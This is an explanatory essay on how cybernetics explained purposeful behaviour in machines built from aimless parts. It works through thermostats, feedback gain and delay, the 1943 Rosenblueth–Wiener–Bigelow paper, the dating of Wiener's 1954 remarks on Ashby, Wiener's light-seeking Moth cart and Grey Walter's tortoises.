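# How machines made of purposeless parts come to pursue goals: Wiener's claim and the bottom-up robots

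## What does it mean to say that a machine has a goal and its parts do not?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It took shape in the 1940s around the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. One of its founding claims was that an assembly of ordinary parts, none of which has any aim, can behave as a whole the way purposeful animals do. Engineers had been building such assemblies long before then. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, credits the earliest documented one to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. His water clock kept its own supply at a constant level, much as the float valve in a toilet tank does. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots on a related principle, with no central planner and no stated goal inside. People still disagree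 about whether any of these machines really has a goal, partly because they use the relevant words loosely. A household thermostat is simple enough to help define those words.

### A thermostat, part by part

An old mechanical thermostat contains a thin strip with a different metal on each face. The two metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends one way in heat and the other way in cold. Its free end carries an electrical contact. In a cold room, the strip bends until this contact touches a fixed one and closes a circuit, which switches on a heater. The heater warms the air, the air warms the strip, and the strip bends back and breaks the circuit. A dial moves the fixed contact, which changes the temperature at which the circuit breaks.

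That account doesn't mention warmth as an aim. The strip bends as the temperature changes. The switch either passes current or doesn't. The heater gives out heat while the circuit is closed, and the room loses heat through its walls, faster when the air outside is colder. Each piece would do the same in a machine with another use. In the eighteenth century, for example, the clockmaker John Harrison put a two-metal strip into a marine chronometer, where its bending corrected for changes in temperature. A *part* (or component) is a piece of the machine, such as a sensor, a switch, a motor or a simple control circuit, described without mentioning what the whole machine achieves. Calling the heater "the thing that keeps the room at 65 degrees" doesn't fit this definition, because it describes something the heater cannot do alone.

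The parts do hold a temperature once they are connected. A control-engineering textbook from Pearson describes a house where the outside air stays at 50°F and the thermostat is set to 55°F, then raised to 65°F at 6 a.m. The furnace runs until the room reaches 65°F, then shuts off. The room cools, and the furnace starts again once the temperature falls slightly below the setting.

Suppose the furnace has to run a third of the time to keep the room at 65°F, and then someone opens a window, which doubles the rate at which the room loses heat. The room cools faster, so the strip closes the circuit sooner and the furnace runs two thirds of the time. The average temperature barely changes, even though no part detects the window. (If the window were large enough to quadruple the heat loss, the furnace would run continuously and the room would settle near 61°F.) *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*,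 another chapter of Cziko's book, makes the same point about a car's cruise control, which senses only speed but still compensates for hills, headwinds and a heavy trailer.

*Behaviour* here means any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, the wide sense used in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). *Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that tends to bring about a particular end state and corrects itself when disturbed. The heated room fits this definition, and so does a pendulum, which swings back towards the centre when pushed to either side. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in *Design for a Brain* (1952), accepted the pendulum as a case and used it to argue that matching a response to a disturbance is not unique to living things. Rosenblueth and colleagues limited purpose to active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies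 the energy of the response. This excludes the pendulum, which only returns the energy of the push. A furnace burns fuel, so the thermostat qualifies on either view. Both views describe what a thing does, and leave open whether doing it is enough for having a goal.

### Feedback, gain and delay

The heated room corrects itself because its causes form a loop. The temperature bends the strip, the strip sets the current, the current controls the heat, and the heat changes the temperature. *Negative feedback* is control in which the gap between the present state and a target state drives action that shrinks the gap. In positive feedback, the returning effect enlarges the gap, as when a faint sound builds into a howl because a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker. Following Wiener's diagrams, *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* divides a feedback device into a sensor, a comparator that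 finds the difference between the reading and the target, and an effector that acts on the difference. The mechanical thermostat has no separate comparator. Its strip either touches the contact or doesn't, and the contact's position serves as the target.

Reversing one part is enough to turn negative feedback into positive. If the strip is mounted backwards, heat closes the circuit and cold opens it. Every part still works and the dial is still set to 65°F, but the room now moves away from that temperature. At 66°F, the furnace turns on and the room gets hotter, while at 64°F the furnace stays off and the room cools towards the 50°F outside.

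*Gain* is how strongly a feedback loop reacts to a given error. An ordinary thermostat answers any error with full heat or none, so gain is easier to see in a heater whose power varies. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* gives the rule for such a heater as

$$W = P\,(T_s - T_o)$$

where $W$ is the power, $T_s$ the setting, $T_o$ the actual temperature and $P$ the gain. Suppose that the room loses heat at a rate $k\,(T_o - 50)$, with $k$ standing for how leaky it is. The temperature comes to rest where the heat coming in equals the heat going out. For a setting of 65°F, a gain of four times $k$ leaves the room at 62°F, and a gain of fourteen times $k$ brings it to 64°F. Some shortfall always remains, because with no error at all the heater would give no heat. On this reckoning one would simply turn the gain up as far as it goes.

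The right parts in the right order may still fail to produce goal-directed behaviour if the quantities are wrong, because of *delay*, the time an action takes to show up at the sensor. A heating element stays hot after the current stops, so the temperature in the University of Exeter's oven swings well beyond the small gap that designers deliberately leave between the switch-on and switch-off points. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener worked out the simplest case, a loop whose correction arrives a fixed time late. Such a loop settles only if the multiplier on the returning error stays below one. With a multiplier of one half, an error of 4 degrees comes back as −2, then +1, then −0.5, until it dies away. With a multiplier of 1.5, it comes back as −6, then +9, then −13.5. A real heater would reach its maximum output and the swings would stop growing, but the room's temperature would never settle.

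### What belongs to the whole

Ashby used a gas thermostat to argue that stability belongs to the assembled system and not to any single part. In the thermostat, a capsule swells with heat and moves a lever, which turns a gas tap. He listed six links in the loop, from the effect of temperature on the capsule to the effect of the flame on the capsule's temperature. Even if a designer fixes five of them, the stability of the whole still depends on how the sixth relates to the rest. Reversing one link makes the thermostat unstable, and reversing a second makes it stable again, so someone who put the parts together at random would have an even chance of a stable thermostat. Ashby added that two systems that are each stable alone may become unstable when joined, and that two unstable ones may form a stable whole. Examining the parts separately therefore cannot show whether the assembly will hold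 a temperature.

Such a feature is usually called *emergent*, meaning that it is present in the behaviour of the whole in its surroundings but not specified in any single part. Emergent features can still be explained. The steady temperature of a heated room is emergent, and anyone can see why it happens by following the loop from the strip to the heater, through the air of the room, and back to the strip. The definition includes the surroundings because the loop runs through them. If the strip is in one room and the heater in another, the same device will overheat the second room while the first stays cold.

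The thermostat is a halfway case. No single part keeps the temperature steady, but the position of one contact sets the target of 65°F, and anyone can move that contact.

### Whose purpose?

The purposes of the people who make and use a thermostat are easy to mistake for the machine's own. The manufacturer made it to control heating, and the occupant turns the dial to be comfortable, but we can't infer from either fact whether the device has a purpose of its own. Rosenblueth and colleagues used examples to distinguish the two kinds of purpose. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's movement doesn't head toward any final condition. A gun may serve its user's purpose, but the user can also fire it at random. They held that a target-seeking torpedo differs from both because reaching a goal is intrinsic to how it performs.

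By that test, the thermostat belongs in the same class as the torpedo. Its end state can be far from what anybody wanted. Suppose someone puts a lamp under the thermostat that keeps its strip ten degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The heater now stays off until the room has cooled to 55°F and the strip to 65°F. From then on, the device holds the room at 55°F, even with the windows open. This defeats the purpose of both the manufacturer and the occupant, although the loop is working perfectly. Its end state was always a strip at 65°F, which meant a warm room only while the strip and the room were at the same temperature. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* states the general rule that a control system controls what it senses.

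Someone still chose the setting of 65. Cziko sees this as the fundamental difference between engineered control systems and organisms, because the levels that a living body maintains seem to originate inside it. A person can reset a thermostat directly, but a passenger who wants a driver to slow down can only ask. The distinction may not hold for all machines, since it describes how engineers usually build control systems and doesn't rule out a machine that arrives at its own setting. But the thermostat doesn't do this, so it can't support the whole of Wiener's claim by itself.

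### Three ways to get a goal from parts without one

A whole might have a goal that its parts lack in at least three ways.

- **Built-in target.** The designer wires one feedback loop that settles at a chosen state, as in the thermostat.
- **Found equilibrium.** The machine changes its own wiring at random until it reaches a state that lasts. The standard example is Ashby's homeostat, which Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, describes as four connected electrical units that cycled through random feedback settings until all of them came to rest.
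- **Interacting reflexes.** Several simple responses, together with the surroundings, produce an outcome that none of them specifies. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), reprints notes on a small wheeled robot, or "tortoise", that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built. It drove towards lights and butted its way past obstacles, and in doing so it gradually cleared the floor and sometimes left the obstacles neatly against the wall, though it had no circuit for tidying.

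Saying that a machine has a goal can mean that it has a built-in target, that it finds an equilibrium, or that its reflexes interact to produce an outcome, and each claim needs different evidence. To establish a built-in target, an observer can disturb the machine, watch it return, and find the setting inside. For a found equilibrium, the observer must also show that the machine started from wiring that did not work, and ask how much the builder had already decided by fixing what counts as rest. For interacting reflexes, the observer can run each response alone, or change the surroundings, and see whether the outcome disappears. Repetition matters too, because a row of obstacles against a wall could be luck, and "tidiness" is the observer's description.

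### Chronology

The 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues came out of wartime work on anti-aircraft prediction, and Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls it central to the founding of the field. The machines followed within a few years. The homeostat first appears in Ashby's notebooks in November 1946, and the University of Illinois Archives date its construction and first successful test to March 1948, the year Wiener published *Cybernetics*. Walter began work on the tortoises in spring 1948, according to IEEE Spectrum. Holland reports that he had shown two of them to the press by December 1949, described them in *Scientific American* in May 1950, and gave his main published account in *The Living Brain* in 1953. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, presented a maze-solving machine in 1951 at one of the Macy conferences, where the American cyberneticians met, and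 Ashby demonstrated the homeostat there in 1952. Digital computers then drew research towards programs that manipulate symbols. Valentino Braitenberg returned to the idea of building behaviour up from simple responses in *Vehicles* (1984), a short book about hypothetical carts whose sensors drive their wheels (summarised in a University of York review, 1998). In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Rodney Brooks (1985) set out a way of controlling real robots in layers, with higher layers able to override the signals of lower ones. It appeared as an MIT memo in September 1985 and as a journal article in March 1986.

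## What did Wiener claim about purpose in machines, and when?

Wiener first published on purpose in machines in 1943 and was still returning to the subject in the 1960s. One important passage dates from 1954 but is easy to misdate, because the book it appears in first came out in 1950. He wrote the 1943 paper with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which must be aimed at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. The project failed, but according to Pickering, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. Engineers had long used feedback. The new step was to describe machines, animals and people in the same terms. Pickering connects that step with Rosenblueth's thinking, so Rosenblueth probably deserves part of the credit given to Wiener.

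### Sorting behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study any object by its input and output. The output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and the input is any outside event that modifies the object. They deliberately left out the object's internal organisation, which they assigned to "functional" study. Their broad definition of behaviour covers almost everything, so they narrowed it through a series of two-way splits, each time dividing only one of the two groups further.

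| What the split depends on | The half they divided again | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the energy | Active: the object supplies the energy of its response | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Direction towards a final condition | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless, or random: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Signals from the goal during the movement | With feedback: a machine that steers by the light of its target | Without feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
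| Extrapolation | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a stimulus |

The soaring bird counts as passive because it only controls energy that remains outside it, in the moving air. The word "random" fits the roulette wheel better than the clock, which is orderly and is classed as random only because it doesn't move toward a final condition.

The three defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event, as when the torpedo hits the ship. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defended the idea of purpose by starting from human action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses to drink, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. They called this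 a physiological fact and suggested that it explains why experimenters who stimulate the motor regions of the brain produce a movement without a purpose, and so fail to reproduce a voluntary act. This is weak support, since the experiments could have failed for many other reasons. The defence also relies on what happens inside a person, which is odd for a method that looks only at outward behaviour.

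The third split includes a class of purposeful behaviour without negative feedback, although the paper also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it. Timing explains how such a class is possible. A snake sees the frog before it strikes, but the strike is so fast that a signal probably couldn't travel from the eye through the nervous system to the muscles in time to alter it. The frog's position therefore directs the movement only at the start. In the paper's mechanical example, someone sets a machine to run into a lamp although the machine is insensitive to light. The only signal from the goal goes to the person who aims the machine, and it's hard to see why the purpose should belong to the machine.

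Continuous feedback works better than a single aimed movement, especially when the target moves, but it can overshoot. The paper compares this problem to the effects of damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Patients with such damage may show no obvious trouble at rest, but when one lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings back and forth more and more widely until the water spills. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback misses its target in the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Wiener returned to the comparison in *Scientific American* in November 1948, with a pencil in place of the glass. Too little feedback from the muscles leaves a person unable to pick it up, and too much produces an uncontrollable swing known as purpose tremor. This is the most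 concrete evidence in the early writings that one description fits both machines and bodies, because it covers how each of them fails. It is still only an analogy, since two things can oscillate alike for different reasons.

The last split separates the amoeba, which only follows a stimulus, from the cat, which runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The cat predicts one path, the mouse's, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also predict the stone's path. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of a still higher order. (Anti-aircraft fire would be at least second-order by this count, since the aircraft and the shell each have a path.) An animal's senses limit what it can predict. They held that a bloodhound on a trail makes no prediction, because scent gives information only about location, not time. They thought the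 gap between humans and other mammals might lie partly in how many orders of prediction each nervous system can manage.

They acknowledged that their classification was partly a matter of choice. Each division picks out one interesting feature and lumps everything else together, and behaviour could just as well be divided into continuous and discontinuous. They preferred their own scheme partly because it drew attention back to purpose and partly because it applied equally to machines and living things. The scheme therefore can't serve as independent evidence that a torpedo and a cat have purposes in the same sense. They made the more modest factual claim that nobody had yet found a qualitative difference between machines and living things that would force scientists to study them by different methods.

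They held that machines and living things can behave similarly without having similar structures, and they found many differences in how the two are built. A television receiver of the time handled a picture one point after another, at about 20 million points a second, while a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working at the same time.

### A new meaning for "teleology"

*Teleology* traditionally means explaining things by the ends they serve. Scientists had come to distrust it because it seemed to put the cause after the effect. If a torpedo turns because it is going to hit a ship, a future event explains a present one. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that in discarding this backward causation, scientists had also discarded the useful notion of purpose. They kept the word but narrowed it to mean purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the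 object is controlled by the error, the difference between its present state and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose.

That definition doesn't require a future event to cause a present one. The torpedo turns because of a signal it receives at that moment, so the explanation of each turn is the same even if the ship escapes. A teleological machine can therefore be completely deterministic, and the opposite of teleology becomes simply behaviour without this kind of control. The definition is more precise than the old one, but it leaves out most of the old meaning and doesn't help explain what an eye is for or why torpedoes exist.

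The definition also fits poorly with the method, because the three had promised to ignore internal organisation, yet "controlled by the error" describes what goes on inside. Suppose two carts each drive straight into a lamp, the first steered by a photocell and the second aimed well with its wheels locked. An observer can't tell them apart from a single run, although only the first is teleological.

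The observer can do better by moving the lamp halfway through the run. The first cart turns to follow it and the second misses. The method allows this test because it compares inputs with outputs. But a third cart, carrying a recorded schedule of the lamp's movements, would follow the lamp as faithfully as the first until somebody moved it in a way that wasn't on the schedule. Disturbing a machine in new ways can make feedback a very likely explanation, but "feedback" is still a conclusion about the mechanism. The three make a similar lapse in the paper when they remark that a machine needs a suitable structure, as well as a photocell, to trail a moving light predictively.

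Later readers have tended to remember the mechanism but forget the method. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a paper on AI agents, credits the three with showing that goal-directedness can be understood as a "structural property". That is a fair summary of their definition, but it is nearly the opposite of their declared approach.

### What belongs to 1950 and what to 1954

Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) was a popular version of *Cybernetics*, without the mathematics. He revised it substantially for a second edition in 1954. Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, an online bibliography, lists a first edition of 241 pages and a 1989 reprint with 199 pages of main text. The reprint follows the 1954 version, but Monoskop files a copy under "1950/1989", so a reader could easily mistake 1950 for the date of its text.

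This matters most for a passage about Ashby, in which Wiener praises the "brilliant idea of the unpurposeful random mechanism which seeks for its own purpose" through learning. He adds that a machine designed to avoid certain kinds of breakdown will nearly always look for purposes it can fulfil. The passage in this form dates from 1954. A footnote a few pages earlier recommends Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) and Walter's *The Living Brain* (1953), but that is weak evidence for the date, because Wiener could have added the footnote to older paragraphs. Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian of science, gives better evidence in his introduction to the 1989 reprint, where he compares the editions. He lists the comment on Ashby among the additions and reports that Wiener learned of this work only in the early 1950s.

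The 1950 edition was more political than the 1954 one. Heims quotes its stated aim, which was to explain what machines could do in fields that people had thought purely human, and to warn against exploiting those powers selfishly. Wiener wrote it as a protest against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. In 1954 he rebuilt the book around the physicist Willard Gibbs and the idea of a universe governed by probability. The chapter "Progress and Entropy", which now contains the Ashby passage, was much longer in 1950. In it Wiener wrote more about the history of inventions and discussed American dependence on foreign oil, copper and tin, a possible energy crisis, and carcinogens in synthetic food. At the end of the first edition, he attacked the Church, the Communist Party and American anti-communism, and complained that Americans worshipped "know-how as opposed to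 know-what".

Those pages discuss human purposes. Heims doesn't say whether the 1950 text also had an earlier remark on the purposes of machines, so we can't claim that Wiener wrote nothing on the subject in the book that year. We can safely draw a conclusion only about the Ashby passage.

A statement in another work can be securely dated to 1950. In a paper from their exchange with the philosopher Richard Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes them asking what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human drives the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. This repeats the 1943 position. Somebody has fitted the car with its sensors and given it a built-in target, so the example does not address the further claim that a machine can come upon a purpose by itself.

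### Purposes that nobody put in

Wiener's 1954 argument for that further claim starts from a machine with a haphazard structure. Some of its arrangements are close to equilibrium and last, while others are far from it and soon give way to something else. Anyone who looks at the machine after a while will therefore probably find it in an arrangement that lasts, and its parts will seem to work together. Wiener compared this with natural selection, in which living things vary in many directions, the badly adapted ones disappear, and the remaining pattern looks intended. He argued that both appear purposeful without having been purposefully constructed, because purposelessness "is in its very nature transitory".

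Up to this point he had argued only for an *appearance* of purpose. In the next paragraph he wrote that the mechanism "seeks for its own purpose" and that machines look for purposes to fulfil. He gave no further argument for the stronger wording, and no cases to support the "overwhelming majority". He also passed quickly over a difficulty he had noticed, which is that the most lasting state of all is maximum entropy, or complete and uniform disorder. He called this a "great trivial purpose". If lasting were enough, a cup of tea would fulfil its purpose by going cold. Some other criterion has to separate the interesting equilibria from the dull ones, and in Wiener's own sentence the designer supplies part of it by deciding which breakdowns the machine must avoid. Ashby's homeostat offers a way to test how much is left for the machine to supply.

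Wiener himself distinguished the two kinds of case when he wrote that we can build purpose into machines and that machines will also look for purposes of their own. In this report's terms, the first is a built-in target and the second is a found equilibrium.

Wiener didn't put either point as goals arising from parts that have none. The 1943 paper doesn't discuss whether a torpedo's components lack aims, because its method leaves the components out. In the Ashby passage, the lack of purpose is in the haphazard construction of the whole machine. The familiar formula is a later summary, and its closest match comes from Brooks. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) quotes him, from 1990, on how "seemingly goal-directed behavior emerges from the interactions of simpler non goal-directed behaviors". The formula is a defensible summary of Wiener, because he described photocells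 and thermocouples purely by their electrical effects and then treated machines that contain them as purposeful. But Brooks was describing interacting reflexes, which neither the torpedo nor Ashby's machine illustrates.

### Two qualifications

In the 1954 text, Wiener wrote that terms such as "life", "purpose" and "soul" are "grossly inadequate to precise scientific thinking". People coined them for a familiar group of things that seemed to belong together, and it is unclear whether they apply to something new that shares only some of the features. His example was the virus, which persists and multiplies but lacks other marks of life. We can broaden the word "life" to include viruses or narrow it to exclude them. He regarded that choice as a matter of convenience, and thought the same about whether to call a machine alive.

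He preferred to say that machines and organisms can both be pockets of decreasing entropy, places where order grows for a while although the surrounding world becomes more disordered. They do this through feedback, which means acting on what has happened rather than on what should have happened. For example, if a lift's outer door opened just because the lift was due, a passenger might step into an empty shaft, so engineers make the door wait for a signal that the lift has arrived. The figures on a music box have no such signal and dance through a fixed pattern whatever happens around them.

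The warning probably doesn't undo the claim about purpose, although it does loosen it. Wiener went on using the word a few pages later, in the passage on Ashby. The 1943 paper already contained a similar concession, that its definition of purposeful behaviour was so vague as to be "operationally largely meaningless" but the concept was worth keeping because it was useful. Wiener didn't claim on either occasion to have discovered what purpose really is, and he thought the vocabulary couldn't be used to prove that machines have genuine goals.

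Wiener also qualified his claim by listing, in the 1954 text, what a life-imitating machine needs. It must have effectors, the equivalent of arms and legs, and sense organs that register both outside conditions and the machine's own success or failure. The feedback may be a simple reflex, or it may be a form of learning, in which past experience changes a whole policy of behaviour. Wiener wrote that for all these forms of behaviour, "and particularly for the more complicated ones", there must be "central decision organs". These determine what the machine does next from the information fed back to it, which it stores in something like a memory.

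Wiener used "decision" in a broad sense. In his account, the simplest devices decide between two alternatives, such as opening or closing a switch, and a nerve fibre decides whether to carry an impulse. At a junction between nerve cells, the decision may depend only on whether enough incoming fibres have fired. A thermostat's contact would also make decisions in this sense. "Central" is a stricter condition, and Wiener used the word deliberately, since he had written earlier in the book that both animals and machines report their actions back to a "central regulatory apparatus".

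Directly after the remark on decision organs, Wiener turned to machines that run towards or away from light, including his own cart, the Moth or Bedbug. He wrote that they are easy to make and that several of them carrying lights will show complicated social behaviour, as Walter had described. This is the nearest he came in these pages to describing interacting reflexes. He thought engineers might soon use some of the possibilities, but he called the existing machines "nothing but scientific toys". Brooks later took the opposite view of central control. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* quotes a 1991 description of his approach, in which there is "no central locus of control".

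## How can a few sensors and motors make a machine seek light?

Wiener wanted his light-seeking cart to demonstrate the idea, from his work with Rosenblueth and Bigelow, that voluntary movement depends on feedback, though he admitted that the cart could look at first like a mere show of skill. If the idea was right, a machine with suitable feedback loops should break down in some of the same ways as a damaged nervous system. Wiener discussed the plan with Jerome Wiesner of MIT's electronics laboratory, and Henry Singleton built the machine at their suggestion. It had what Wiener called "a simple fixed built-in purpose". They called it the Moth when it was set to steer towards light and the Bedbug when it was set to steer away.

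### From the photocells to the tiller

The machine was a small three-wheeled cart. A motor drove the rear axle, and a tiller steered the single front wheel. Two photocells faced forward, one covering the left quadrant and the other the right. They formed opposite arms of a bridge, a circuit that gives no output while its two sides balance. When one cell received more light than the other, the bridge produced a voltage whose sign depended on which cell received more and whose size depended on the difference.

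Suppose a lamp stands to the left of the cart's path. The left cell receives more light, so the bridge produces a voltage. An amplifier strengthens this voltage and passes it to a small positioning motor, which moves one of two sliding contacts on a potentiometer (a resistor that gives a different voltage at each point along its length). The contacts no longer match, so a second voltage appears between them. A second amplifier sends this voltage to another positioning motor, which turns the tiller left and moves the other contact with it until the two contacts match again. The cart curves left, which brings the lamp closer to straight ahead and evens out the light on the two cells. As the bridge returns to balance, the first contact moves back to the middle and the tiller follows.

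The operator could turn the Moth into the Bedbug just by reversing the output of the bridge. The parts after the bridge worked as before, but a lamp on the left now moved the tiller to the right, and the cart kept turning until the lamp was behind it. This looks like a change of purpose, although the same kind of change in a thermostat, mounting its strip backwards, looks like a fault.

The cart's built-in target is equal light on its two cells, which usually means that a lamp is straight ahead. If two equally bright lamps stood in front of the cart, its cells would receive equal light when it pointed midway between the lamps, so the Moth should head for the gap.

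The real cart was less reliable than this description suggests. In May 1950, Wiener showed it to a theatre audience in Boston before a student production of *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play about robots. He clapped and called it by its stage name, Palomilla, and it came out from behind a curtain, following a flashlight that his assistant held. According to the *Harvard Crimson* review reprinted in Cyberneticzoo's *1949 – Wiener's Moth "Palomilla"*, it stalled often and once ran back into the curtain. The page also reproduces a long-exposure photograph of the cart in a corridor. The light swings from side to side as someone walks backwards with it, and the cart's track swings the same way, which shows that the cart was adjusting its course to follow the light.

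### How delay spoils the steering

A simple modern model shows why the amplifiers mattered so much. It leaves out most of the cart's machinery. Let $\theta$ be the heading error, the angle between the direction in which the cart points and the direction of the lamp. Suppose that each photocell points outwards at an angle $\alpha$ from the cart's centre line, and that its reading is the brightness $L$ times the cosine of the angle at which the light arrives. The difference between the two readings is then

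$$L\cos(\theta-\alpha) - L\cos(\theta+\alpha) = 2L\sin\alpha\,\sin\theta$$

If the cart turns at a rate proportional to this difference, all the constants combine into one number, $k$, which is the gain of the steering loop:

$$\text{Moth: } \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -k\sin\theta \qquad\qquad \text{Bedbug: } \frac{d\theta}{dt} = +k\sin\theta$$

The two equations differ only in sign. Both carts can hold a straight course with the lamp exactly ahead or behind, since $\sin\theta$ is zero in both cases. For the Moth, a small steering error shrinks when the lamp is ahead and grows when the lamp is behind, while the reverse is true for the Bedbug. Both equations assume a lamp far enough away for its direction to stay the same as the cart moves.

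In practice the amplifiers and motors take time to act, so the cart steers by an error that is already out of date. If the delay is $\tau$ seconds, the Moth's equation becomes

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -k\sin\theta(t-\tau)$$

*Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) uses the same equation for roots. For small angles, $\sin\theta$ is nearly equal to $\theta$, so the behaviour depends only on the product $k\tau$. Wang derived the two critical values with elementary mathematics in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (2014), after failing to find a derivation in textbooks.

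The lower critical value is the largest $k\tau$ at which the error can decay smoothly, as $e^{-\mu t}$. Substituting this decay into the equation gives $\mu = k e^{\mu\tau}$, or $xe^{-x} = k\tau$ with $x = \mu\tau$. Since $xe^{-x}$ is never larger than $1/e$, about 0.37, no smooth decay satisfies the equation when $k\tau$ is above that value, and the cart has to overshoot.

At the upper value, the cart swings from side to side forever, and the swings stay the same size. A steady swing $\cos(bt)$ satisfies the equation only if the delay is a quarter of a cycle ($b\tau = \pi/2$) and $b = k$, so the upper value is $k\tau = \pi/2$, about 1.57. Between the two values, the error keeps changing sign but dies away (*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, 2020).

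In one hypothetical case, the delay is half a second and the cart has been pointing 10 degrees to one side of the lamp when the steering comes on.

| Gain $k$ (per second) | $k\tau$ | Heading error after the initial 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Falls to 7.0° after half a second, 4.5° after one second and 1.7° after two, without overshooting |
| 2 | 1.0 | Swings to −5°, +2.4° and −1.1°, and settles |
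| 4 | 2.0 | Swings to −15°, +21° and −29°, and keeps growing |

With a gain of 0.6, the delay helps a little. A cart with no delay would still be 3 degrees off after two seconds, because it would start turning more slowly as soon as the error began to shrink. With a gain of 4, the swings grow without limit in the small-angle equation. In the full equation, the turning rate cannot exceed $k$, so the swings level off at about 80 degrees to either side. The cart keeps weaving even though every part is working and the bridge still has the right sign.

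The gain also depends on the lamp, because $k$ includes the brightness $L$. Light from a small lamp becomes four times as strong when the distance halves. A cart with a gain of 0.6 at 4 metres would have a gain of 2.4 at 2 metres, and its swings would start to grow at about 1.75 metres. That last figure isn't reliable, since the lamp's direction changes quickly at close range and a real photocell may not respond in proportion to the light. Still, the same cart could approach steadily from across a room and start weaving near the lamp.

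### Two loops and two tremors

Wiener wanted the cart to reproduce two human tremors. Intention tremor, the overshooting that he and his colleagues had discussed in 1943, appears only when a person reaches for something. In Parkinsonian tremor, the hand shakes at rest and steadies when the person uses it for a task, so someone in the early stages of Parkinson's disease can even be a successful eye surgeon. Wiener thought both tremors came from excessive feedback, but in different loops.

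In the loop for intention tremor, light from the lamp reaches the photocells, which control the tiller. The tiller steers the cart, and the cart's direction changes the light on the cells. Wiener called this *voluntary feedback* because he saw a voluntary action as essentially a choice among tropisms, which are automatic turns towards or away from a stimulus. The other loop runs from the potentiometer to the tiller's motor and back, and holds the tiller wherever the first loop sets it. Wiener compared this to *postural feedback*, which keeps the joints that aren't directly involved in a movement under mild tension to give the moving muscles a firm base.

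Each loop had its own adjustable amplifier, so the operator could overload either one. Turning up the first made the cart swing more and more widely as it sought or avoided the light. This corresponds to the largest gain in the table. Turning up the second made the tiller tremble in the dark. Wiener explained that the first loop works against the second and reduces its feedback, so a light can bring the tremor under control. He wrote that mathematics supports this account of the tremors but didn't give the derivation in the book. The model above can't test his account because it has only one loop.

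The US Army Medical Corps photographed the cart's tremors, compared the pictures with photographs of patients, and used them to teach army neurologists. The comparison shows that too much gain in a holding loop *can* cause a tremor that stops during purposeful action. It is much weaker evidence that patients shake for this reason. Neurologists now trace Parkinson's disease to the loss of dopamine-producing brain cells, which have no counterpart in the cart.

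### Walter's tortoises

While Wiener was writing about the Moth, Grey Walter wrote to him about a similar machine. Wiener didn't yet know how it worked, but he told his readers that it differed from his own in having "a determined but variable purpose". Cyberneticzoo attributes this remark to the 1950 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. If that is correct, Wiener was already writing about the purposes of machines by then, at least purposes that someone had built in.

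Walter was a physiologist who assumed that all behaviour has a physical mechanism, but he couldn't tell how complicated the basic mechanism had to be. In an essay on cybernetics, he explained why he began with two elements. A single element can only be on or off, while two that can affect each other have seven possible states: neither is active, only the first is, only the second is, both are active independently, the first drives the second, the second drives the first, or each drives the other. He hoped to learn whether rich behaviour could come from the connections between elements rather than from how many there are.

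His two elements were vacuum tubes used as amplifiers, each controlling a relay, an electrically operated switch. The tortoise was driven by its front wheel, which sat at the bottom of an upright column with a photocell at the top. A steering motor could rotate the column, always in the same direction. The wheel and photocell turned together, so the photocell always pointed the way the wheel was driving, and a shroud blocked light from every other direction.

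Each relay sent current to the driving motor when closed and to the steering motor when open. The second relay could supply full current, the first only about half. These connections produce the four patterns of behaviour described in the operating notes that Holland found in the archives of Walter's institute.

| Situation | First relay | Second relay | Driving motor | Steering motor | What the tortoise does |
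|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No light in view | Closed | Open | Half speed | Full speed | Explores in a looping path |
| Moderate light | Closed | Closed | Full speed | Off | Heads roughly towards the light |
| Very bright light | Open | Closed | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Shell pushed out of place | The two switch alternately, about once a second | | Varies | Varies | Butts, turns and recoils until clear |

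Moderate light triggers only the second relay, because the signal reaches it after passing through both amplifiers. The first relay receives the signal after only one stage of amplification, so the light must be much stronger to trigger it. As a result, the tortoise approached a lamp and then turned away from it at close range.

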